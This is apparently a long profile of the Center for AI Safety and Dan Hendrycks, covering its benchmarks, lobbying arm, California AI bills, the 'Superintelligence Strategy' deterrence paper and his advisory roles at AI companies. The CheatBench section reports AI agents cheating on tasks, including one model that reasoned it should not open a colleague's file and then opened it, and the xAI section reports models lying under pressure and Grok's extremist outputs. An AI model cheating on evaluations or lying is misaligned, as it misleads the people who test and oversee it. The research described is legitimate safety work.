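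This reply is partly fair, because an expert who disagrees with an answer may be wrong. But even by the makers' figure, about 385 public answers would be in dispute. Disputed answers hardly mattered when models scored 8 percent, but they matter a great deal near the top of the scale, where a model might lose points for being right. The makers have promised a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. *HLE-Verified* (2026) systematically revises the test and classifies faults in its questions, answers and worked solutions, including missing assumptions, incomplete answers and circular reasoning. Outsiders could do this work because the center had published the questions, the answers and the reasoning behind them.

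The exam is in tension with the center's research rule. The center labels it a "capability benchmark", so it isn't safetywashing. But Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as an implicit competition between developers, and a famous exam gives companies a target to train for. The exam's makers argue that scientists and policymakers need a common measure of how fast AI is improving. The rule as written doesn't settle whether that is worth the extra competition, because it covers research that improves models, not research that measures them.

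### CheatBench

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fits the center's rule better. It gives AI agents a difficult assignment and access to material they are forbidden to use. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to use that material, whether or not it succeeds.

In one of the tasks, an agent competes to work out where a photograph was taken, using visual clues and geographic knowledge. The image file contains a pointer to another file with the exact coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to open the second file counts as cheating. Other tasks involve proving a conjecture when a claimed proof is available, or playing chess with access to a chess engine. The benchmark has ten categories, weighted equally in the overall score. Nine count attempts to cheat, and the tenth measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards what the user believes or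 stands to gain from.

Overall rates for the nine agents tested ranged from 11.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 47 percent. Hendrycks has advised xAI, and the center's new president used to work there, but Grok's last place is some evidence that these ties did not influence the results.

In the most striking case, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had to design a protein for a manager assessing its skills. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's submission. It concluded in its recorded reasoning that it shouldn't look at or copy the file, but its next action was to open it.

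Phan and colleagues deliberately left most prohibitions unstated, reasoning that an interviewer does not list every way to cheat either, so some agents may not have understood that they were not supposed to look. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work often reduced cheating substantially. This could mean that some agents had misread the situation, or that the reminder alerted them that they were being tested. Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, since the reminders did not stop the cheating, and one of them raised the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

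The scores also depend heavily on the setting. Excluding the tenth category, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6 percent of the time in the software Meta provides and 96.6 percent of the time in a general-purpose alternative. In the chess task, changing one sentence of the prompt cut cheating sharply. CheatBench is therefore better at showing that cheating is common than at ranking products whose scores are close. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planned.

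### Computing, courses and publications

Academic researchers often lack the hardware to study large models, and the center has let them use its own. Its cluster had 256 A100s, Nvidia processors used to train and run AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. Access was free and intended mainly for professors. By the end of 2024, the cluster had served about 350 researchers and supported 109 papers, 77 of them in 2024, according to the center's review of the year, *AISN #45* (2024).

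The Center for AI Safety has disclosed the posts of 16 of the researchers, all professors, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. One paper the center supported, a broad assessment of the trustworthiness of GPT models, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2023. Another found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. A third introduced a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. Other papers covered detecting Android malware and flaws in source code, topics that have little to do with effective altruism's usual concerns.

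University researchers' use of the cluster is the best evidence that they value the center, although free computing would attract them whatever they thought of its views. The center later stopped taking general applications and for a time admitted new outside users only if they held AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, one of the center's supporters.

The Center for AI Safety's teaching has shifted towards people outside machine learning. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis published the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in December 2024, and 240 people took the online course based on it that year. The center now advertises the course as training more than 1,000 "future AI safety leaders". It also offers a shorter introduction through the teaching platform Coursera, and neither course leads to a degree.

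The center has kept some links with philosophy since its philosophy fellowship, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. The philosopher Simon Goldstein co-wrote a survey of AI deception with Hendrycks in 2023 and now helps edit the center's magazine. A newer program, the AI and Society Fellowship, gives researchers three months to study how institutions and policies could cope with advanced AI.

In the summer of 2024 the center invited 20 people, 14 of them professors specializing in hardware security, to discuss the governance of AI chips. At the NeurIPS conference that year it ran a workshop on the safety of AI agents, which accepted 34 of 51 submissions. The center also ran SafeBench, a $250,000 prize competition for new safety benchmarks, with support from Schmidt Sciences.

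The center's newsletter for general readers had over 24,000 subscribers at the end of 2024, and its 74th issue came out in June 2026 (Hiscott 2026). The center also posted its 2024 review on the EA Forum, so it still wanted to reach effective altruists more than a year after Open Philanthropy's exit grant.

In April 2025 the Center for AI Safety launched AI Frontiers, a magazine of expert commentary. The magazine accepts outside submissions and selects them for the importance of their ideas and the accessibility of their writing, without peer review. It describes itself as supported by the center, and Hendrycks's author page on the site says the center funds it. Neither description names a separate legal owner. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief, and Zhang, with whom he founded the center, is executive editor. Hendrycks has written at least five articles for the magazine, including a reply to critics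 of his proposals on deterrence.

### Authors and reviewers

The Center for AI Safety says that it publishes at top conferences, and its 2024 record supports this. Its review of that year highlights six research projects. NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, had accepted four of them, including *Safetywashing* and the paper on WMDP. The other two were a method for making a model's safeguards harder to remove and Humanity's Last Exam, which was still unfinished.

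Much of the center's conceptual work contains no experiments for conference reviewers to check. For example, "Eigenism" (2026), written by Hendrycks alone, proposes an ethics for a world in which AIs can be copied, paused and merged.

The share of authors with university ties varies considerably between papers. *Safetywashing* has 12 authors, six of whom gave a university affiliation, and three of those six also listed the center. An affiliation need not mean a faculty post, since students have one too. Nine people from the center and 13 from Scale AI organized Humanity's Last Exam, while academics supplied questions. *CheatBench* has 13 authors, all of whom worked at the center when they did the research. A few people co-wrote many of the papers, including Long Phan, Richard Ren, Adam Khoja and Mazeika, who has been writing papers with Hendrycks since 2018.

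The center has also published with its supporters. "A Definition of AGI" (2025) proposes to measure AI against the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, using an established theory of human intelligence. Its 31 authors include Bengio, Song and many other professors, but also Jaan Tallinn, one of the center's largest known donors, and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy paid for SafeBench and Hendrycks's fellowship. Schmidt also co-authored "Superintelligence Strategy", the center's main policy paper, along with Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. University researchers sometimes write with industry partners too, but less often with the people who fund them.

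## The lobbying arm, SB 1047 and the national-security argument, 2023 to 2026

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was founded in July 2023, two months after the Statement on AI Risk. As a 501(c)(4), it is not subject to the lobbying limits that apply to CAIS as a charity.

Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, said that CAIS had been "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers", including the California state senator Scott Wiener, about having an organization for more direct policy work. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, reprinted the remark during the fight over Wiener's bill. Lawmakers may well have asked for help, though Calvin also had a reason to describe it that way.

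With its 2024 budget of $7.2 million, CAIS could have spent about $510,000 on lobbying that year under the numerical test. The Action Fund paid outside lobbyists $501,237 in 2024, according to Siviq, which reproduces the fund's tax return. If CAIS had done this lobbying itself, the added cost of staff time would probably have put it over the limit.

### How separate the two organizations are

Hendrycks heads CAIS and is also president of the Action Fund, where he reported working five hours a week without pay in both 2023 and 2024. According to Intellispect, the board in 2023 also included a secretary, a treasurer and Varun Krovi, who runs the Action Fund day to day.

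By the 2024 return, the Action Fund's board had only two voting members, one of whom counted as independent. The two were almost certainly Hendrycks and Krovi, because Krovi's salary accounts for all the pay that went to directors and officers. Krovi was an employee, so the independent member must have been Hendrycks. The IRS definition of independence depends mostly on whether the organization or a related one pays the board member. The Action Fund did not pay Hendrycks, and it told the IRS that it had no related organizations.

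That answer may be technically correct. For nonprofits, the test is roughly whether the same people control a majority of both boards, and Hendrycks made up only half of the Action Fund's board. But the Action Fund also reported that a consolidated audit covered its accounts, and accountants usually consolidate two nonprofits when one controls the other. The return does not name the other organization, but it is most likely CAIS.

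The returns show no money passing between CAIS and the Action Fund, but money from CAIS could easily have gone unidentified. The Action Fund made no grants in 2023 or 2024, so it gave nothing to CAIS. It reported no contributions from related organizations in 2023, but it did not count CAIS as related, so any gift from CAIS would have appeared among the ordinary contributions, whose donors are confidential. In 2024 it also received donated services or office space worth $98,798 from a source it did not have to name.

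The Action Fund's one known large donor is Jaan Tallinn, who gave it $1.6 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc*. If the money arrived that year, it made up about 45 percent of the Action Fund's $3.5 million in contributions. He gave another $772,000 in 2025, bringing his total to almost $2.4 million, more than the $1.69 million he gave CAIS itself in the three rounds on record. The Action Fund therefore depended more visibly than CAIS did in the same period on the network that funds work on existential risk.

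The CAIS Action Fund's senior staff came from government. Its *Action Fund Team* describes Krovi as a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill who helped shape the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Brian McGrail, its policy lead, had advised the deputy secretary of commerce, according to Lawfare's *Brian McGrail*. These are ordinary Washington careers, and neither biography mentions effective altruism. The Action Fund paid Krovi $293,975 in 2024 and had four employees.

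The Action Fund also shares CAIS's web domain. A CAIS job advertisement on Simplify describes a role that sets the center's federal advocacy strategy and liaises with the Action Fund "to ensure alignment on advocacy and policy priorities". Sister organizations are allowed to coordinate like this as long as they keep their finances separate. In practice, it makes sense to treat the Action Fund's positions as those of CAIS's leadership.

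The Center for AI Policy is a separate organization that also lobbied Congress about catastrophic risks from AI. It had its own lobbyists and spent $483,720 on federal lobbying between December 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1. The Action Fund registered as a federal lobbyist in September 2023 and reportedly spent about $420,000 on federal lobbying in 2025. That figure is not comparable with the $501,237 for 2024, which covers only fees to outside lobbyists but may include work in California.

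### SB 1047 and the models it covered

Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters. The version that the legislature passed covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million.

Some rough arithmetic shows how large that is. The Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, managed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second in training, so reaching the threshold would have taken

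10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $139 million. Only a handful of companies could afford that in 2024. A company that adapted someone else's covered model took on the duties only if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations.

Before training a model, a developer would have to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how the developer would test it for dangerous abilities. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would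 check compliance every year from 2026, and the bill would protect employees who reported violations to the authorities.

The shutdown duty was especially controversial because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, an entry on InfluenceWatch, a site critical of activist groups, describes the early bill as requiring a shutdown across all copies. The final text limited the duty to models and copies the developer controlled.

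### What the Action Fund did for the bill

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means proposing or helping to draft it and then lobbying for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Action Fund, Economic Security Action California, and Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI. When the state senate passed the bill in May, Calvin praised it for setting "clear, predictable, common sense legal standards for AI companies".

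The Action Fund's spending rose with the campaign, from $139,139 in 2023 to $2,394,762 in 2024. Legal fees accounted for $476,914 of the 2024 total, up from $16,415 the year before. The return doesn't show how much of this spending was for SB 1047, but the bill is the only legislation it names. CAIS also commissioned a poll in which 77 percent of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety before release. As a sponsor's own poll, it is a poor guide to how people would react after hearing the opposing arguments.

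Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, wrote in the magazine Pirate Wires that CAIS and Hendrycks had "drafted the bill in all but name". He meant this as an accusation, but sponsors in California normally help write bills, and the legal fees are consistent with that. His more serious complaint was that Wiener had listened to a small group of advocates and ignored many of the people the law would affect.

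### Opposition and amendments

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate catastrophic risks, so that companies would not face different rules in each state. Several prominent California Democrats also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna.

Many academics also opposed the bill. From the New World lists Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among them and says that hundreds of researchers called the bill unworkable. Li worried about open-weight models, which university researchers depend on. A developer that might be liable for what others do with a model may decide not to release it. Kenneth Stanley, another AI researcher, wanted a narrower bill aimed at near-term harms.

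The academics Hinton, Bengio and Russell also urged the governor to sign the bill, so the debate partly continued the argument over the extinction statement. Musk supported the bill too, although it would have applied to his company xAI. Opponents pointed to the sponsors' funding from effective altruists, and to Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing, as a conflict of interest.

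Wiener amended the bill in August, partly in response to Anthropic. The new version:

- dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned state agency for overseeing the largest models
- required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, a familiar legal standard, in place of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe
- removed the threat of perjury charges for false statements to the state
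- stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties until a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat

The last change removed much of the bill's power to prevent harm, because a developer that skipped its tests might never be fined if no harm followed. In return, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it did not fully endorse the bill. The other large developers still opposed it.

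### The veto, and SB 53

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, so a large model would face strict rules even when performing simple tasks.

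The first objection gained some support within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. V3 competed with leading American models despite using only about a thirtieth of the computing power in SB 1047's threshold. On the other hand, a developer knows before training how much it will spend, but it can't know everything customers will do with the model. A rule based on use would also do little about a stolen model.

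Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on a different approach. Their report favored transparency, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above both the computing and cost thresholds | Developers using more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year |
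| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not forbidden, but the developer must publish a report on the model |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
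| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, mainly staff who assess or manage the risks |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 lets the public see a company's promises and lets the state punish the company for breaking them. It leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that SB 1047 would have opened to review by the courts.

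The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53, but people from the earlier campaign were involved. Calvin had moved to Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which sponsored the new bill. Another sponsor was the Secure AI Project, which Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks's co-author from 2022, had helped found. The Action Fund's most ambitious campaign failed, but it probably helped make a weaker law possible.

### The turn to national security

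The Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the IRS in both 2023 and 2024 that it promoted policies to "reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", the same language CAIS uses. On its website, it now describes its aims as American leadership and protection from national security threats, though its appeal for donations on the same page still refers to reducing "global-scale risk".

In 2024, From the New World called this sort of change a disguise, arguing that effective altruists had begun to present laws for slowing AI as counterterrorism. It quoted a complaint from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people at other organizations privately agreed with the institute but gave the public a "watered-down version". The institute openly advocates stopping AI development, so it has a motive to see other organizations as timid.

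After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, lobbyists who wanted Republicans to listen had a reason to talk about China instead of AI safety. The next month his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. But the Action Fund had already hired Krovi in 2023, and its endorsement of export controls has consequences whatever the motive. "Superintelligence Strategy" is also too detailed, and its advice to hawks too strange, to be just a change of wording.

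### The argument of "Superintelligence Strategy"

Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025. Schmidt had chaired a national commission on AI and security. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which does business with the Pentagon. A few months earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build advanced AI.

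They thought such a program would be dangerous, and they argued against racing to build superintelligence, by which they meant AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

1. AI may soon be able to do AI research. A developer could then run thousands of copies at once, each working much faster than a person, and compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year. The paper calls this an "intelligence recursion".
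2. A state that completed the process first might gain a lasting military advantage over everyone else, for instance by finding a way to neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons.
3. If the state lost control of the process, the result could threaten its rivals too. They therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
4. Rivals do not have to wait. They could spy on the project, bribe or blackmail its staff, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks, or in the last resort bomb its data centers, which are large, fragile and hard to hide.
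5. Every state can foresee this and should expect its own bid for superintelligence to fail, so it has little reason to start one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It presented MAIM partly as a description of existing conditions, arguing that the major powers could already sabotage each other's projects. It also advised states to make the standoff safer by agreeing on how sabotage would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and keeping projects open enough that no state attacks out of mistaken fear.

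Deterrence was the first of the strategy's three parts. The second was nonproliferation, which meant keeping advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third was competitiveness, which included making more chips in the United States. A country could therefore keep competing in AI as long as it did not try to build superintelligence on its own.

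### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

The comparison with nuclear weapons is the weakest part of the argument. In the Cold War, an attacker could expect annihilation in return. Under MAIM, a state that is caught may only lose a data center. Suppose a successful bid is worth V to a state, a failed one costs it C, and rivals have a probability s of stopping it. The bid is worth making if

(1 − s) · V > s · C, or s < V ÷ (V + C)

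If the prize is worth nine times the loss, rivals must be able to stop the project more than 90 percent of the time to deter it, but a 10 percent chance is enough when the loss is nine times the prize. The paper describes the prize as near-total power over other states, which makes its value enormous. Deterrence then requires either almost perfect sabotage or the threat of something much worse than sabotage.

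"Superintelligence Strategy" answers that a rival could threaten to escalate from cyberattacks to missiles and, if necessary, to targets other than data centers, which raises C. This makes deterrence more credible but also makes a war over AI more likely. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, criticized the plan on roughly these grounds in March 2025, doubting that threats of preventive attack would keep the competition stable.

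Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the effective altruist research group Rethink Priorities, objected that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. Outsiders may not know when a rival has moved from using AI to help its researchers to letting AI do the research. A government could therefore wait too long for certainty or attack an ordinary commercial project on suspicion. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more sympathetic and proposed ways to fix MAIM, including an earlier threshold for action.

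Hendrycks and his CAIS colleague Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers later in 2025 with "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option". They argued that critics were demanding more precision than deterrence has ever had, since nuclear powers also left their red lines vague. They also argued that large AI projects are hard to conceal because they need huge amounts of electricity and many employees, any of whom might talk. Finally, they argued that a state that rejects deterrence still needs some way to stop a rival, and that a treaty without good verification would not be enough.

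The reply is fairly convincing on secrecy, at least while building the most advanced AI takes a very large data center, but less convincing on thresholds. By 2026 AI was already doing a growing share of the research at leading labs, and no government had attacked a data center to stop this or announced that it crossed a line. The line may be further off, but if every step looks like a small extension of the last one, a rival may never find the moment to carry out its threat.

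The objections also came from both inside and outside effective altruism. Wildeford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute share much of Hendrycks's concern about superintelligence, but disagreed with him and with each other about strategy. RAND's objections drew on the study of war.

### Chips and American leadership

The CAIS Action Fund's proposals to Congress closely match the second and third parts of the strategy. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* begins with chip manufacturing. The United States depends almost entirely on factories in Taiwan for its AI chips, so a Chinese invasion would cripple American AI while China's own production continued. The Action Fund wants more federal investment, faster permits and easier immigration for skilled workers.

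It also wants the government to enforce export controls better, keep a registry of the most advanced chips, and require chips to stop working if they end up in an unauthorized country. Providers of advanced models would have to check who their customers are, as banks do. The list includes protection for whistleblowers, as SB 1047 did, but no shutdown duty, outside audits or licensing system. Part of the list is out of date because it calls for leadership by the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that the Trump administration renamed in June 2025.

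The CAIS Action Fund's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act* supports a bill in Congress that would require AI chips to verify their location. It estimates that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

Location checks can work by timing. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer and measures the time t until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than

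d = c · t ÷ 2

where c is about 300,000 kilometers per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the true distance is usually much shorter. The method can show that a chip is near a server in Texas, and therefore not in China, but a slow reply proves nothing, because the network might just be congested.

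In its endorsement, the Action Fund says this needs no "kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". That is hard to reconcile with its own list of priorities, where it supports "hardware-level geofencing" that makes a smuggled chip unusable. A chip that disables itself in the wrong country has a kill switch in any ordinary sense. The bill is narrower than the Action Fund's full program, so chip companies and foreign buyers have some reason to suspect that location checks are a first step.

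The Action Fund also joined a coalition led by senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, that aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, the Action Fund promises to support investment in AI and computing. Promoting faster AI investment is odd for a group that grew out of a warning about extinction, though "Superintelligence Strategy" tries to separate healthy competition from a race to superintelligence.

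The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, said on the EA Forum that it would "directly and openly urge" Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. It listed its main worries as bioweapons, intelligence explosions and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems. It wanted laws that would change what developers had an incentive to build. The Action Fund shares the concern about weapons, but its public priorities focus on foreign adversaries and criminals and include little about AI systems escaping their developers' control.

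Still, effective altruists don't all use the same political arguments. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began as a team at Rethink Priorities, has published research on location verification for chips. Open Philanthropy helped establish Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI as a question of national security and competition with China. The Action Fund's talk of American leadership therefore doesn't show that it has left the EA network. But such talk does depart from the movement's usual ideal of impartial concern for everyone, because treating American advantage as a goal gives some people's interests more weight.

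### The call for a pause in November 2026

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, Hendrycks went further and called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, Constantin reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (2026). He had given up his advisory posts at AI companies hours earlier.

He told the panel that he had once preferred narrow technical rules, but that the companies had obstructed them for years and something "more blunt" was now necessary. The midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and he thought politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly. SB 1047 is an example of the kind of rule he meant, since it would have required much less than a pause and most of the large developers still fought it.

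His pause would still let developers train narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and models that produce speech. They could also keep selling access to their existing models. During the pause, they would make those models more reliable, close the loopholes that let users get around safeguards, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proposal is milder than the word "pause" suggests, because it would protect much of the industry's present income.

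It is also a large change of position. "Superintelligence Strategy" had rejected a moratorium because armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger one, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Both problems remain. A pause in the United States alone would leave Chinese developers free to catch up unless the threat of sabotage restrained them, as Hendrycks may expect.

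Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, told the panel that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Constantin reports that Hodak also considers today's models to be artificial general intelligence already, so in his view a pause would come too late to prevent it.

Enforcement could be less intrusive at first, because inspectors would monitor data centers and most people would never notice. A training run at SB 1047's threshold took tens of thousands of chips, and the largest runs since then have used far more. Inspectors could find the data centers used for such runs from their electricity use and from chip sales, and the registry and location checks that the Action Fund already supports would help.

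Hodak's objection gets stronger with time, which matters because Hendrycks asked for an indefinite pause. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 29,000 chips would take about 1,300 after three years and about 160 after five, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building. A pause might slow that trend, because large experiments help researchers find more efficient methods, and regulators could lower the threshold as the trend continued. But each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection, and eventually perhaps private individuals.

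## Hendrycks as adviser to xAI, Scale AI and Meta, 2023 to 2026

A pause on the largest training runs would restrict companies that Hendrycks had advised. While running CAIS, he became safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI in July 2023 and later took similar posts at Meta and at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

### How Hendrycks came to advise xAI

After reports in 2023 that Musk would start an AI company, CAIS's newsletter warned that this would probably increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks, who edited the newsletter, emailed Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's senior staff, to ask how the company planned to approach safety. According to TIME, that email led to his recruitment, and he met Musk only late in the interviews.

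Hendrycks stood by the warning when he took the job. He told TIME that competitive pressure was the largest risk factor, and that Musk had "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". He expected Musk's money to make xAI a leading company whoever advised it, so he preferred to be an adviser. But he also called the corporate labs "potentially a bit of a distraction" from a more dangerous race between armed forces. He thought that race had an 80 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that killed most or all of humanity. On that view, advising one company could do only limited good.

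Hendrycks was right that xAI would become a serious competitor. But his case for joining also depended on his advice changing what the company did. Advisers have little formal power and, unlike executives, cannot delay a release or order a test.

xAI paid Hendrycks $1 a year and gave him no equity, terms that he said were meant to avoid conflicts of interest. The company benefited from his name immediately. Its launch page in July 2023 said that Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, advised its team, six weeks after the extinction statement had made CAIS famous. CAIS publicized the appointment too, by linking from its own website to the Verge's report, Peters and Roth (2023), in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*.

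Hendrycks's roles at CAIS and xAI were not always easy to tell apart. The Singapore Conference on AI says on its contributor page (SCAI 2025) that he held the xAI post "independently", but it gives his title as "AI Safety Advisor, xAI" and mentions CAIS only in the biography underneath.

### Scale AI and Meta

Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, that he again had no equity and that the post paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI.

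CAIS and Scale had already been doing research together for about a year and were then preparing Humanity's Last Exam. Scale sells evaluations of AI models as well as data, so a famous exam with its name on it is good advertising. The advisory post added a personal tie to a partnership that both organizations had reasons to protect.

Goldman pointed out that Hendrycks might also be useful politically. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and Hendrycks was close to Musk, who had supported Trump's campaign. Scale already had one link to Trump through its managing director, Michael Kratsios, who had been chief technology officer in the first Trump administration.

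Much less is known about the post at Meta, and its starting date and pay do not appear to be public. Hendrycks's biography from MATS, the mentoring program he had joined in 2022, lists xAI and Scale AI as the companies he advised, but not Meta. So does a copy of his homepage that Longterm Wiki made in April 2026. He may have started at Meta after that, or earlier without advertising it.

One possible link is Alexandr Wang, Hendrycks's co-author on "Superintelligence Strategy". Meta hired Wang from Scale in June 2025 in a deal that also gave Meta 49 percent of Scale (Fortune, 2025). Hendrycks was still advising Scale after the deal. This doesn't show that Wang arranged the later post.

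Meta was a surprising choice for Hendrycks because its leaders had not signed the extinction statement and the company had fought SB 1047. But if he took advisory posts to change companies, he had more to gain at one that disagreed with him.

### xAI's risk framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish policies for handling severe risks. xAI released a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline of May 10 for a final version, and published that version in August.

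Under the final framework, xAI uses MASK, CAIS's honesty benchmark, to judge the risk of losing control of a model. Testers ask the model a neutral question to find out what it believes. They then give it a reason to say something else, for instance by having it play a company's press officer, and record a lie if its answer contradicts that belief. xAI committed to releasing a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases. It reported a rate of 43 percent for Grok 4, its main model at the time.

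xAI's use of MASK suggests that Hendrycks influenced the framework, but MASK was public and xAI's engineers could have picked it without him. The limit is very lenient. A model that lied 49 times out of 100 would pass, and Grok 4 already met the standard when xAI adopted it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, called the framework "dreadful". He objected, among other things, that a test of lying under pressure reveals little about whether a model would try to escape human control.

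Outside assessments of xAI were poor. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave the company a D for its safety practices, the same grade as Meta. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The reviewers included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who had both signed the extinction statement. Hostility toward Musk probably does not explain xAI's grade, since he had given the institute $10 million in 2015. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, scored xAI at 18 percent that month and Anthropic at 35 percent. Hendrycks's presence had evidently not brought xAI up to the level of its main competitors, whose own ratings were unimpressive.

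### The Grok incidents of 2025

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on Musk's social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's standing instructions. It promised to publish those instructions and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and traced the posts to a change that was live for 16 hours. New instructions had told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and had led it to echo users' extremist posts. Problems with Grok continued into 2026. 10News reported a backlash over explicit and antisemitic output that followed product updates.

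xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the Hitler posts, without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called the way xAI had handled safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Both men worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing.

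Hendrycks commented on this dispute on X, writing that xAI had run dangerous capability evaluations on Grok 4, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. xAI had not published the results, so readers had to take his word for it. He was probably telling the truth, and a false accusation deserves a correction, but he was using his own reputation to reassure people about the company.

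Neither MASK nor tests of weapons knowledge would have caught the May and July failures, because xAI caused them by changing the instructions of a chatbot already in use. The failures were more like the accidents that Hendrycks's "Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" blames on poor safety culture, which is some evidence that xAI had not acted on his advice. It is much harder to tell whether he prevented anything worse, because companies seldom disclose mistakes that advisers help them avoid.

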